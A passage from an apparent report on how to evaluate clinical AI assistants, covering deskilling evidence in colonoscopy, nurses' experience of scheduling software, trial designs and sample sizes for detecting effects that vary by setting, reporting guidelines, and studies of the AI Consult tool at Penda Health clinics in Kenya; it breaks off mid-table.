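It is far from certain that the software caused the drop in adenoma detection. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, only weeks after the software arrived. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The extra patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, but the researchers didn't know why 37% of the patients had come. The doctors may also have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. The study also had no comparison centres that went through the same months without the software.

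There are other reasons for caution. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which could partly be chance if they had just had an unusually good three months. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, barely changed, from 0.062 per colonoscopy before to 0.063 after.

Even if the software was responsible, the endoscopists may have lost focus rather than skill. They had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and it seems unlikely that they forgot how to find adenomas in three months. Budzyń and colleagues think the endoscopists came to rely on the software and became less focused without it. In support, they cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while using such software. A loss of focus could wear off once the software was gone.

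A later Norwegian trial fits this explanation. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after it was removed. They measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. For the six experienced endoscopists, that share was 28.3% before the software, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven inexperienced ones, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's skill had changed significantly by the end.

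The two studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. For the experienced endoscopists in Norway, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval overlaps the Polish interval and is consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%. The Polish team also tested doctors who were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegian team tested doctors who no longer had it. The evidence about beginners is weak because three of the inexperienced endoscopists in Norway did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

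Okumura and colleagues studied more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies at one centre over three years. According to an editorial about their study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, unassisted detection did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. However, the team included developers of the software, and Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years anyway. The editorial also describes the Polish decline as worst among less experienced endoscopists, but that study didn't include any. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on skill retention only in the Polish study, so anyone relying on the review would miss both of the more reassuring results.

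Experienced endoscopists now seem unlikely to lose skill permanently, at least after a few months of using the software. Their performance could well drop temporarily on days without it, which would matter to a hospital whose software is sometimes unavailable. The effect on doctors who use an assistant for reasoning, and not just for spotting things on a screen, is harder to predict.

### Nurses who did not choose the tools

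Endoscopists use the software themselves, but *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) is about staff who have to live with tools that somebody else chose. The AI Now Institute, an American advocacy body critical of the AI industry, published the report in November 2026. It opens with a night shift worked by "Susan", who asked for the night off but couldn't find anyone able to override the scheduling software. Over the shift she deals with at least eight kinds of AI. Wells and Park state that Susan is a fictional composite of real nurses' experiences, so her story is a good source of ideas for a dark logic model but isn't evidence that any one nurse has had such a night.

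The research behind the report consisted of eight focus groups with 16 nurses from six states and a workshop with about 60, according to a Chinese news brief, 格隆汇's *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026). All the participants belonged to one union, National Nurses United. Some said that Timpani, scheduling software that the hospital company HCA uses in more than 130 hospitals, had scheduled six shifts in a row, ignored requests for leave and once left an intensive care unit badly short of staff. HCA replied that the opinions of 16 union members can't establish how well Timpani works, and that the software has saved nursing managers a lot of time. Wells and Park accept that their sample is too small to show how common these problems are.

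HCA and the nurses could both be right, because managers use the software and nurses work the shifts. Timpani would look like a success in an evaluation that measured only managers' time, even if every complaint were true. HCA could settle much of this from its own records by counting runs of six shifts, refused leave requests and understaffed shifts for a year before and after each hospital adopted the software, and comparing early adopters with late ones.

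Two other sources give a little more evidence that the complaints go beyond these focus groups. A month earlier, *HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool* (Twenter, 2026) reported complaints about ignored shift preferences at multiple HCA locations, though some of the same nurses may have been involved. National Nurses United's *Risky Business* describes a 2024 survey of 2,300 members, in which 29% said they could not override AI software when they disagreed with it. The union surveyed its own members on a subject it campaigns about, so the true share among all nurses could be much lower.

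Still, the question about overriding is useful for evaluators. The usual logic model for most assistants assumes that a professional will correct the mistakes, which requires permission as well as skill and time. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes an algorithm from Epic, the records company, that many hospitals adopted to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Later evaluations found it much less accurate than the marketing suggested, and nurses had to deal with the results. Epic points to studies in which the algorithm improved outcomes, and has since released a second version that it considers better.

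### Looking for harms that nobody listed

An obvious objection to dark logic models is that people can only list the harms they think of. Bonell and colleagues accept this, and want evaluators to combine the model with open-ended research into effects that nobody expected. The usual methods miss different things:

| Method | Good for finding | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended observation | Workarounds and interruptions that staff no longer think to mention | Rare events, slow changes, and whatever people do differently when somebody is watching |
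| Incident reports | Rare, serious events across a whole organisation | Harm that nobody recognises as an incident, and mistakes that staff are afraid or too busy to report |
| Staff interviews | People's reasons, and effects on colleagues who don't use the tool | Habits people are unaware of, and the views of patients and of staff who have left |

Observation is also expensive for the number of visits it covers. If something goes wrong in one visit out of 200, a researcher who watches 100 visits has only about a 39% chance of seeing it even once. Incident reports cover far more visits, but a rise in reports could mean either more harm or more willingness to report it. Interviewers can ask people whether they have become more willing to report, but people who know which harms the evaluators are worried about may start to see them where they haven't occurred.

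Probably none of these methods would have found the decline in Poland. The 19 endoscopists averaged 34 unassisted colonoscopies each after the software arrived, so a fall of six percentage points means about two fewer patients with a detected adenoma per doctor. Hardly any doctor would notice that over three months, and doctors can't file incident reports about adenomas they didn't see. The researchers found the decline by counting detections, which they did because they already suspected that doctors might lose skill.

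The youth programme is the opposite case, because no count of pregnancies or truancy could have revealed that staff were filling their places with pupils whose schools made them attend. Researchers learned this from qualitative work, too late to measure how much it mattered. An evaluator with a small budget could avoid some of this by spending a week watching and interviewing people, including some who never use the assistant, before deciding what to measure. It would be worth repeating this after a few months, when staff have formed habits that nobody could have described on the first day.

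## Study designs that can detect effects that differ between settings

Evaluators can count the right harm and still miss it, because a tool may cause errors in some places and prevent them in others. Suppose that a hospital's doctors make prescribing errors for 10% of their patients, and that an AI assistant has opposite effects on two types of ward:

| | Errors without the tool | Errors with the tool |
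|---|---|---|
| Surgical wards | 10% | 6% |
| Medical wards | 10% | 14% |
| Both, with equal numbers of patients | 10% | 10% |

A trial that pooled the wards would find no average effect, even though 40 more patients in every 1,000 on the medical wards suffered an error. A larger trial would estimate the average more precisely but would still miss this harm.

Effect heterogeneity means real differences in an intervention's effect between people or settings. In *Realist complex intervention science*, Fletcher, Jamal and colleagues (2016) point out that an average effect can show that an intervention helped more people than it harmed at one time and place, but gives little evidence about its effect in new settings or other populations. They also warn that interventions with a small average benefit can widen inequalities.

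### How many patients it takes

To detect heterogeneity, researchers have to compare one effect with another. This involves four error rates instead of two, and each is uncertain. If there are n patients in each of the four groups, an observed error rate p has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The variances add up when the researchers subtract one rate from another. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the true difference has to be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times its standard error. Squaring 2.8 gives 7.84, and rearranging gives:

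n = 7.84 × [sum of p(1 − p) over the four groups] / d²

Here d is the difference between the two effects. The tool lowers errors by 4 percentage points on surgical wards and raises them by 4 on medical wards, so d is 8 points, or 0.08:

- Sum: (0.10 × 0.90) + (0.06 × 0.94) + (0.10 × 0.90) + (0.14 × 0.86) = 0.3568
- n = 7.84 × 0.3568 / 0.08² = 437

The trial needs about 440 patients per arm in each type of ward, or about 1,750 in all, which is feasible for a large hospital.

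It gets much harder if the tool helps everywhere but helps some wards more. Suppose errors fall from 10% to 6% on surgical wards and from 10% to 8% on medical wards. Now d is only 2 points:

- Sum: 0.0900 + 0.0564 + 0.0900 + 0.0736 = 0.3100
- n = 7.84 × 0.3100 / 0.02² = 6,076

This trial needs about 6,100 patients in each arm for each type of ward, or 24,300 in total. Detecting the average fall from 10% to 7% would take a total of only about 2,700. But the hospital would probably use the tool on both types of ward, so it may not need to know which benefits more. It makes sense to plan a trial around differences large enough to change a decision, especially those where the tool helps some patients and harms others.

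Most trials of these tools are far smaller than either example. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 randomised trials of generative AI in medicine, with a median of 100 participants. Splitting 100 participants into four groups would leave 25 in each, and an error rate of 10% would mean two or three errors per group.

Researchers also can't test every feature that might matter, because with enough tests an irrelevant one will probably look important by chance.

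### Randomising groups, and counting sites

The calculation so far assumes that each patient's result is independent of the others. This is often unrealistic for an assistant, because doctors can't easily use it for one patient and forget what they learned from it for the next. A cluster-randomised trial therefore assigns whole groups, such as clinicians, wards or clinics, to have the assistant or not. It estimates the average effect of giving the assistant to groups like these.

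The drawback is that patients on the same ward tend to have similar results, since they share its staff and routines. Each extra patient from a ward therefore adds less information than a patient from a new one. To allow for this, researchers multiply the number of patients by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of patients per ward and ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in results that lies between wards. If ρ is 0, clustering does not reduce the effective sample size. If ρ is 1, all the patients on a ward have the same result, so the ward counts as one patient.

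With 50 patients per ward and a ρ of 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98. The required number of patients nearly doubles, from 437 to 865 per arm per type. The trial therefore needs 18 wards in each of the four groups, for a total of 72 wards and 3,600 patients. Detecting the smaller difference, where both types benefit, would take 964 wards.

Recruiting more patients per ward reduces the number of wards needed, but only up to a point. With 500 patients on each ward, the design effect is 10.98 and the trial needs 10 wards per group, for a total of 20,000 patients in 40 wards instead of 3,600 in 72. The trial needs at least 9 wards per group however many patients each ward has, because 437 × 0.02 = 8.7.

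The number of sites matters even more when the question is about the sites themselves. Suppose researchers want to know whether an ambient scribe raises bills more in clinics that insurers pay by the visit. Every patient at a clinic comes under the same payment rule. With one clinic of each kind and a million patients, researchers could measure precisely how the scribe's effect differed between the two clinics, but they couldn't show that the payment rule was the reason, because the clinics might also differ in their managers, their software or the kinds of patients they see.

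If the scribe's effect on bills varies between clinics for such other reasons, with a standard deviation of s, the number of clinics needed under each payment rule is at least:

k = 7.84 × 2 × s² / d²

If s is 3 percentage points, detecting a difference of 4 points takes at least 9 clinics of each kind, and detecting a difference of 2 points takes at least 36. These figures already assume that the researchers measure the effect at each clinic perfectly, so studying more patients at each clinic can't lower them.

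*Initiating change locally in bullying and aggression through the school environment (INCLUSIVE)* is the protocol for a trial of an anti-bullying programme, with a sample of 6,667 students in 40 English secondary schools. Researchers could use data from thousands of students to test whether the programme helped boys more than girls, but they had only 40 schools to test whether its effect depended on good leadership.

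Even with enough clinics, randomising the scribe doesn't randomise the payment rule. The researchers would get a fair estimate of the scribe's effect under each rule, but a difference between those effects could still be due to something else that tends to accompany the rule.

### When every site is going to get the tool

Managers may refuse to leave half their wards without a tool they have already paid for. In a stepped-wedge trial, every ward starts without the tool and researchers randomise the order in which wards get it. A hospital with 12 wards might switch it on in three more wards every two months, so all would have it after eight months. Researchers can see what the tool does during a rollout and compare each ward's results before and after it gets the tool.

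The main difficulty in a stepped-wedge trial, where wards start using the tool in stages, is separating the tool's effect from other changes over time. If errors are falling anyway as new doctors gain experience, the tool may appear to reduce them because most wards have it in the later months. Researchers therefore need to compare wards with and without the tool in the same month. An AI assistant complicates this comparison further because the last wards to start may get a newer version and have less time to learn how to use it. To study whether the effect differs between surgical and medical wards, researchers should include both types in each step.

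If the hospital has already decided which wards go first, researchers can use difference-in-differences. They take the change in wards that adopted the tool and subtract the change over the same period in wards that didn't. Suppose errors fell from 10% to 9% on wards of both types without the tool. On surgical wards with it, they fell from 10% to 6%, and on medical wards with it they rose from 10% to 13%:

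- Surgical: −4 − (−1) = −3 percentage points
- Medical: +3 − (−1) = +4 percentage points

A difference-in-differences study compares the change in error rates in wards that adopted the tool with the change in wards that didn't. It estimates the tool's effect where people chose to adopt it, and it assumes that both groups of wards would have changed by the same amount without the tool. Researchers can check whether the two groups' error rates moved together in earlier years, but this doesn't prove that they would have continued to do so. If a ward adopted the tool because it had just had an unusually bad month, its errors would probably have fallen anyway.

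### Learning how the effect came about

Researchers usually run a process evaluation alongside the trial to find out why a tool helped or harmed. They examine what staff actually received and did, how this produced the results, and how the context shaped both.

*Methodological reflections on using qualitative research to explore the causal mechanisms* describes the qualitative research in the bullying trial. The programme, Learning Together, brought staff and students together in action groups to improve their school, trained staff to resolve conflicts by talking them through, and taught social and emotional skills. Researchers watched the training and meetings, collected checklists and surveys, and interviewed staff and students. One student said they wanted to work hard for a teacher who had listened in the group. The interviews suggested that the groups had this effect only where senior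 staff led them, because nobody else had the authority to make sure people came.

In a trial of an AI assistant, researchers might similarly count how many suggestions doctors opened, watch how they checked them, and compare well-staffed wards with understaffed ones. They should start before anyone knows the trial's result, or they may look only for explanations that fit it.

A hybrid effectiveness-implementation trial studies both whether an intervention works and how to get people to use it. Researchers can randomise the tool and record how staff take it up, or give it to every site and randomise how it is introduced, such as through a one-hour course or weekly coaching. They can also give both questions equal weight. If coaching doubled hospital staff's use of an assistant but errors stayed the same, the hospital would learn that low use had not been the main problem.

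Qualitative comparative analysis looks for combinations of conditions that lead to an outcome. Researchers decide whether each condition is present at each site, and group the sites with the same combination. Here is an invented example with 12 wards that use an assistant:

| Time set aside to check advice | Pharmacist on the ward | Wards | Wards where errors fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3 | 3 |
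| Yes | No | 2 | 2 |
| No | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| No | No | 4 | 0 |

Either condition seems to be enough, and neither is necessary. An average effect for each condition would show this less clearly. A hospital that already has pharmacists on its wards could conclude that it doesn't need to set aside extra time.

The method suits small numbers of sites, but it makes little allowance for chance, and one wrongly classified ward can change the answer. Each extra condition doubles the number of rows, many of which would have no wards. Researchers also need comparison wards without the tool, in case pharmacists or extra time reduce errors by themselves.

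### The dispute over realist trials

In 2012, Chris Bonell and colleagues proposed the "realist randomised controlled trial". Researchers have disagreed since then about whether realist evaluation can be combined with a randomised trial.

*The three stages of building and testing mid-level theories*, a 2015 paper by Jamal and colleagues, describes a method in which researchers first write down context-mechanism-outcome configurations, then refine them with evidence from the process evaluation, and finally test them on the trial's data. The tests include moderation analysis, which checks whether the intervention's effect differs between groups, and mediation analysis, which checks whether an intermediate change, such as a change in students' commitment to school, accounts for the effect.

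Bruno Marchal and other realists had already called the idea "an oxymoron" in 2013. They argued that trials get their statistical power by pooling results, and that information about mechanisms gets lost along the way. Van Belle, Wong and colleagues (2016), in *Can "realist" randomised controlled trials be genuinely realist?*, made three main objections to the 2015 paper:

- It confused mechanisms with activities. Only one of its listed mechanisms, the increased commitment of disengaged students, described how people might respond.
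- It broke configurations up into separate variables, whereas realists want to explain how context and mechanism work together.
- Randomisation and control mean that a trial can test only a few simple configurations at a time.

They have no objection to numbers as such, and accept measurements as partial indicators of a context, mechanism or outcome.

In their reply, *Realist trials and the testing of context-mechanism-outcome configurations*, Bonell, Warren and colleagues (2016) agreed that interventions provide resources, which people may use in ways that trigger mechanisms. Porter, McConnell and Reid (2017) took a third position in *The possibility of critical realist randomised controlled trials*. They accepted that trials don't fit with Pawson and Tilley's realist evaluation but thought trials could fit with critical realism, a related philosophy.

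The bullying trial, which its researchers presented as the first realist trial, has since found that Learning Together reduced bullying but not aggression (Warren, Melendez-Torres and Bonell, 2022, *Are realist randomised controlled trials possible?*). The researchers' theory had predicted that poorer students would benefit more, because ordinary schools did least to engage them, but the trial found no such difference.

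Across all the schools, the researchers found no evidence that the programme worked through school organisation, students' commitment to school or their contact with delinquent friends. They then used the interviews to form a narrower configuration, in which students would gain a sense of belonging, and so bully less, in schools with strong leadership, little bullying at the start and an inclusive culture. The data supported this. Bullying also fell in other schools, but not through belonging. A qualitative comparative analysis suggested that a single mechanism was often sufficient, and that some mechanisms participants had expected to matter most had only an average effect or none.

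Bonell's side has shown that researchers can do this work within a trial, and that the trial can prove their theories wrong. The best example is the result for poorer students, where a randomised comparison failed to support a prediction the researchers had made in advance. The finding about belonging is weaker. Warren and colleagues acknowledge that many of the analyses were exploratory and not in the original protocol, and they ask for future trials to repeat them. The trial also didn't randomise which schools had good leaders or which students came to feel they belonged, so other differences between schools or students could explain the pattern.

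The critics were right about the confusion over mechanisms. Warren and colleagues now say their early description was incorrect, because researchers introduce resources, not mechanisms. The sample-size calculations also support the critics' point that a trial can test only a few configurations, but this limit applies to any study that compares outcomes between sites. Realists who avoid randomisation need just as many sites, and must also rule out other reasons why the sites that adopted a programme did better. Van Belle and colleagues don't show that realists can do this more reliably, and much of their case depends on accepting their definition of a mechanism.

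The fullest defence of combining the methods is *Realist Trials and Systematic Reviews*, a 2024 book from Cambridge University Press. One chapter, *Realist Critiques and Manifesto for Evaluation and Reviews* (Bonell, Melendez-Torres and Warren, 2024), argues that trials can include enough variety to test configurations, and that they are appropriate where experimenters can't control everything that affects the result. In a review of the book, also titled *Realist Trials and Systematic Reviews*, Reedy-Cooper (2026) finds the argument compelling but thinks it unclear how the method would work beyond the book's own case study.

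Realist trials are still rare. *A Comparison of Methods for Testing and Implementing Community Health Interventions*, a 2025 review, found only one that researchers had carried out. A newer one in Nepal may be a better test, because its researchers revised their configurations before the main trial. *School-based group interpersonal therapy for adolescents with depression in Nepal* (Rose-Clarke, Sonmez and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to randomise 48 schools. The researchers had expected the therapy to work better in schools where teachers and students respected each other, but in a pilot with 161 adolescents in eight schools, it seemed to work whatever the school's climate. They had also predicted that hope would cause early improvements, but found no evidence that it did. Eight schools are too few to settle either point, but it was better to find these problems in the pilot than to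 invent new explanations after the main trial.

Choosing a study design for an AI assistant is easier than settling the philosophical dispute. A hospital group that already plans to randomise wards can first write down two or three context-mechanism-outcome configurations, then measure the contexts and mechanisms in them and interview staff in wards with different results. Evaluators would learn more from this than from an average effect alone, even if realists prefer a different name for the design.

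Costs can also differ between settings. Economic evaluators typically estimate whether an intervention is worth its cost on average, while realist evaluators often leave costs out. *Bringing together realist and economic approaches* (Fletcher, Dalkin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed attempts to combine the two and found relatively few. Most used realist methods to decide which costs and benefits to count, as in a study that compared ways of providing hospice care at home.

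In their review, Fletcher, Dalkin and colleagues suggest including the cost of people's responses as well as the cost of the resources. For an assistant, that would mean counting the time doctors spend checking its advice as well as the licence fee. Checking might take little time on a ward with a pharmacist and much longer on one where doctors have to look everything up. The reviewers think evaluators still need more guidance on how to do this, and their review informed the development of such guidance.

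### When the tool changes during the study

Ko and colleagues note that suppliers often update commercial models without publicly recording the changes. Several versions that perform differently have shared the name "GPT-4".

Suppose an assistant cuts errors from 10% to 6% for the first half of a trial, and the supplier then replaces it with a version that cuts them only to 8%. The trial's overall result would be a fall to 7%, which is wrong for both versions. A trial would need about 24,300 patients to distinguish the two effects, by the same calculation as for two types of ward. Researchers have several ways to deal with version changes during a trial.

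Researchers can freeze the assistant's version, which makes the result easiest to interpret. The supplier has to agree to keep the old model running and not to change the prompt or other software. Researchers should decide beforehand what would justify ending the freeze, such as a dangerous fault. By the time they publish, though, hospitals may only be able to buy a newer version.

Researchers can allow updates to the assistant and log them. If the software records the version and date with every answer, they can compare patients treated under each version with control patients from the same weeks. They shouldn't use control patients from before the update, because staffing and illnesses may have changed since then. Logging takes little effort and is worth doing even in a trial with a frozen version, in case somebody changes the version by mistake.

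An adaptive design lets researchers change a trial according to rules they set in advance. They might add a new version of the assistant as a third arm, or drop an old one that is clearly worse. The rules have to account for repeated testing, because checking for an effect at five evenly spaced points, using the 5% level each time, gives about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. Statisticians therefore set a stricter threshold for each check.

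Finally, a hospital network could run a short trial for every major update, randomising wards or patients to the new or old version. To detect a rise in the error rate from 6% to 8%, each trial would need about 2,550 patients per version, before allowing for clustering. A network with 500 suitable patients a week would take about ten weeks to recruit them, so it couldn't keep up with monthly updates. Short trials also can't detect slow changes such as loss of skill.

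For most assistants, the best plan is probably to freeze the version for one main trial, log everything, and use benchmarks to screen later updates for obvious faults. The hospital could then run short trials only for updates that change what the assistant does or how staff use it. Researchers disagree about how much change to allow, even in early studies. *New Reporting Guidelines for Healthcare AIs Released* reports that the experts who developed the DECIDE-AI guideline had mixed opinions on modifying a system during its evaluation, because changes can make the results harder to interpret.

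### What researchers have to report

DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline for early, usually small studies of AI systems that support clinical decisions. In *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) ask researchers to state the system's version and report any changes to it during the study, including when and why it changed and any change in outcomes that followed. They also ask researchers to report how users learned to work with the system, how much they used it, and when and why they departed from its advice. This information would help another hospital judge whether its own staff are likely to respond the same way.

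Under CONSORT-AI, the 2020 reporting guideline for randomised trials of AI interventions, researchers have to name the version of the AI system. The accompanying guidance adds that they should report whether the version changed during the trial and why. They also have to describe how people handle the information that goes into the system, what expertise this requires, and how the output contributed to decisions. In a companion guideline for use before a trial starts, *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues (2020) ask researchers to describe the setting and the skills and instructions that users will need.

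In *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence*, Martindale, Ng and colleagues found that the typical AI trial met 90% of the CONSORT-AI requirements, although many didn't report the AI's version properly. Reporting is worse for generative AI. Of the 74 reports that Ko and colleagues examined, 23% fully reported the version and 34% fully described how people handled the inputs and what expertise they needed. A report had to answer every relevant question to count as full, and many gave part of the information.

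All 23 reports on tools for clinicians fully explained how the output contributed to decisions. Only 6 of the 38 reports on tools for patients and other lay people did, although lay people may need the most help interpreting an answer.

Even a trial that follows CONSORT-AI perfectly may not describe a language-model assistant in enough detail for anyone to reproduce it. The guideline's checklist doesn't include the system prompt, which only 27% of the reports provided, or settings such as temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. Ko and colleagues cite an experiment that gave GPT-4o four emergency cases 250 times each at five temperatures. When the cases included findings from a physical examination, the leading diagnosis was correct every time at a temperature of 0 but only 89.4% of the time at 1.

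Newer guidelines for language models cover more of this. Under TRIPOD-LLM (2025), researchers should report the model's name, its version, the last date of its training data and details of the prompts. MI-CLAIM-GEN (2025) covers every component, including any model that searches documents for the assistant. Neither is specifically for randomised trials, and in an October 2026 review, Ko and colleagues found no guideline that was. They recommend extending CONSORT-AI to include all components, the date of use, the system prompt, the settings and whether people used a website or a direct software connection.

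Researchers should identify the assistant they tested and, where privacy allows, publish results for each site, along with the site's staffing, payment rules and actual use of the tool. Readers could then better judge whether the result is likely to apply at their own hospital. One trial may have too few sites to show which of these factors affect the result, but other researchers could combine its results with those of later trials.

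## A clinical assistant in Kenya studied by four methods, and a comparison in Nigeria

Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, introduced the assistant AI Consult in February 2024, and researchers have since studied it in four ways. A hospital reading about its trial can therefore check the result against interviews, case reviews and experience with an earlier version, which is rarely possible for such assistants. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and diagnose and prescribe on their own.

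### How AI Consult works

In the first version, officers had to ask for advice. They clicked a button in the patient's electronic record, chose a kind of feedback (such as a short summary or a full review), and got a written answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The second version, introduced in January 2025, checks every visit without anyone asking. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the steps:

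1. The officer fills in one of the main fields in the record (the complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves on.
2. The software sends GPT-4o what the officer has recorded so far, without the patient's name or other identifiers. The prompt includes a summary of Kenyan guidelines and examples of problems of different severity.
3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggestion, on average in under three seconds.
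4. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore. Red appears as a pop-up that the officer has to acknowledge before continuing, though the officer can still leave the plan unchanged.

Patients don't see the assistant's check. Penda had considered running it only when a patient left the room for the laboratory or pharmacy. In testing, officers had often explained the plan to the patient by then and found it awkward to take it back, so Penda moved the check earlier. A benchmark would not have revealed this problem, because the advice was the same either way.

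### What the records showed

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which officers had used the first version of the assistant. The physicians could compare each officer's first notes, the assistant's advice and the final notes to see which suggestions the officer had taken up.

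They judged 99% of the answers fully or mostly consistent with local guidelines. About 3.4% contained something false or invented. In one of these, the model expanded "FGC", which officers use for "fair general condition", to "female genital circumcision".

In 115 visits (7.8%), the advice included a potentially harmful recommendation, most often an unsuitable medicine. Officers were poor at keeping out this bad advice, adopting it fully or partly in 67 of those visits (58%). The officers' first notes had raised safety concerns in 547 visits, and the advice reduced or removed the risk in 118 of these (22%). Overall, more visits became safer than became more dangerous. Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result of the advice.

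The reviewers looked only at the longest type of answer, the "comprehensive consult". By September, officers chose it alone in about 9% of the visits where they used the tool, so the 7.8% may not apply to the shorter answers they preferred. The review also had no comparison group, and some officers might have corrected their notes without any advice.

### Why officers asked for advice, or didn't

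Use of the first version rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months in 2024, according to the software's logs. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) combined the logs with interviews, focus groups and observation to explain the rise. Their study involved 42 staff, 26 of them clinical officers.

Officers mostly asked for advice when a case seemed difficult or unclear, and often didn't when it looked familiar. Obong’o and colleagues warn that a tool like this "is liable to overconfidence-related underutilisation". An officer who is confident but wrong about a familiar-looking case has no reason to click the button, so the tool is least likely to help where it could correct the most. If the tool checks every visit, officers no longer have to decide whether to ask for advice, though they still have to decide whether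 to act on it.

Staff opinions were much less reliable evidence of the tool's effects. Officers rated 31% of the answers, and 99.5% of those ratings were a thumbs up. For part of the same period, physicians reviewing records found potentially harmful advice in about one answer in thirteen. Officers who mistake a harmful suggestion for a good one won't give it a thumbs down. One interviewee also said the tool made patients happier, but in the later trial of the second version, patients were equally satisfied with and without it.

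### Fewer errors, with a lot of encouragement

From January to April 2025, Penda gave the second version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues, who work at Penda and OpenAI, compared visits to the 57 clinicians with the tool and the 49 without it, nearly 40,000 visits in all. OpenAI paid for the study. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

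In March and April, the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). In the first month, treatment errors had been only 4% lower, and the confidence interval included the possibility of no effect.

During that first month, clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved about as often as the comparison group, whose alerts the software generated but hid. Penda then began to promote the tool. Colleagues coached each other, managers tracked how clinicians responded to alerts, and Penda told clinicians how they ranked. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the comparison group.

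Korom and colleagues see this as evidence that active promotion matters. It probably does, but Penda also repaired the software in the first month, when answers had become slow and red alerts didn't always appear. The study can't separate the effect of the coaching from that of the repairs, because Penda didn't randomise the coaching. The 13% is therefore the effect of the software, coaching and rankings together, and another clinic that bought only the software might see a smaller effect.

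Clinicians also seemed to learn from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first check of at least one field was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and hardly changed among those without it. This slightly eases concern about loss of skill, although clinicians may partly have learned to write notes that avoid red alerts.

The same doubt applies to the error rates, because the physicians read notes and never met the patients. If a clinician asks a woman whether she is pregnant but doesn't write down the answer, a reviewer may count this as an error. An alert that gets the clinician to write it down would remove the error without changing the care. Notes got longer with the tool, and errors in taking a history, which depend most directly on what clinicians write down, fell the most, by 32%. Treatment errors fell by 22% in GPT-4.1's ratings of the visits, compared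 with 13% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest this difference may be because a similar model had helped to shape the notes.

UCSF's *Editor's Pick*, a commentary on the study, suggests that unusually high baseline error rates may have inflated the reductions. Two published figures are enough to estimate the baseline for treatment. The tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits:

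- Absolute fall: 1 / 13.9 = 7.2 percentage points
- Baseline: 7.2 / 0.127 = about 57% of visits

The raters found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without the tool, though two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained one. Yet among patients who answered a follow-up call eight days later, only 4.3% of those seen without the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 3.8% of those seen with it. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients have no follow-up data.

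Penda's safety reports describe two deaths that can't be seen in the averages. In the comparison group, where the software ran hidden from clinicians, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after the software had generated several red alerts. In the group with the tool, an infant with low oxygen died during the first month. The model had recommended giving oxygen, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw the alert.

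### What happened to patients in the trial

The American health organisation PATH (2025) sponsored the trial and, when announcing it, said the aims included reducing missed diagnoses and unnecessary repeat visits. Agweyu and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 to use AI Consult and 51 to work with it switched off, and enrolled 9,691 patients from April to July 2025.

Research assistants phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days without knowing which group each patient was in. Treatment failure meant a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to higher-level care, or a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family physicians, who also didn't know the patients' groups, decided which cases counted as failures.

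| Outcome | With AI Consult | Without it | Adjusted comparison (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | Odds ratio 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | Odds ratio 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Better rating for the recorded diagnosis | | | Odds ratio 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Better rating for the treatment plan | | | Odds ratio 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
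| High patient satisfaction | | | Odds ratio 1.02 (0.70 to 1.49) |
| Spending on antibiotics per patient | $3.71 | $3.85 | $0.15 less ($0.04 to $0.25 less) |

The raw and adjusted figures for treatment failure show effects in opposite directions because the two groups of patients were unevenly spread across the clinics. The example below uses the real numbers of patients at the two clinics where the groups were most unequal in size, but the failure rates are invented. In the example, the assistant cuts failures by a quarter at each clinic.

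| | With the assistant | Expected failures | Without it | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
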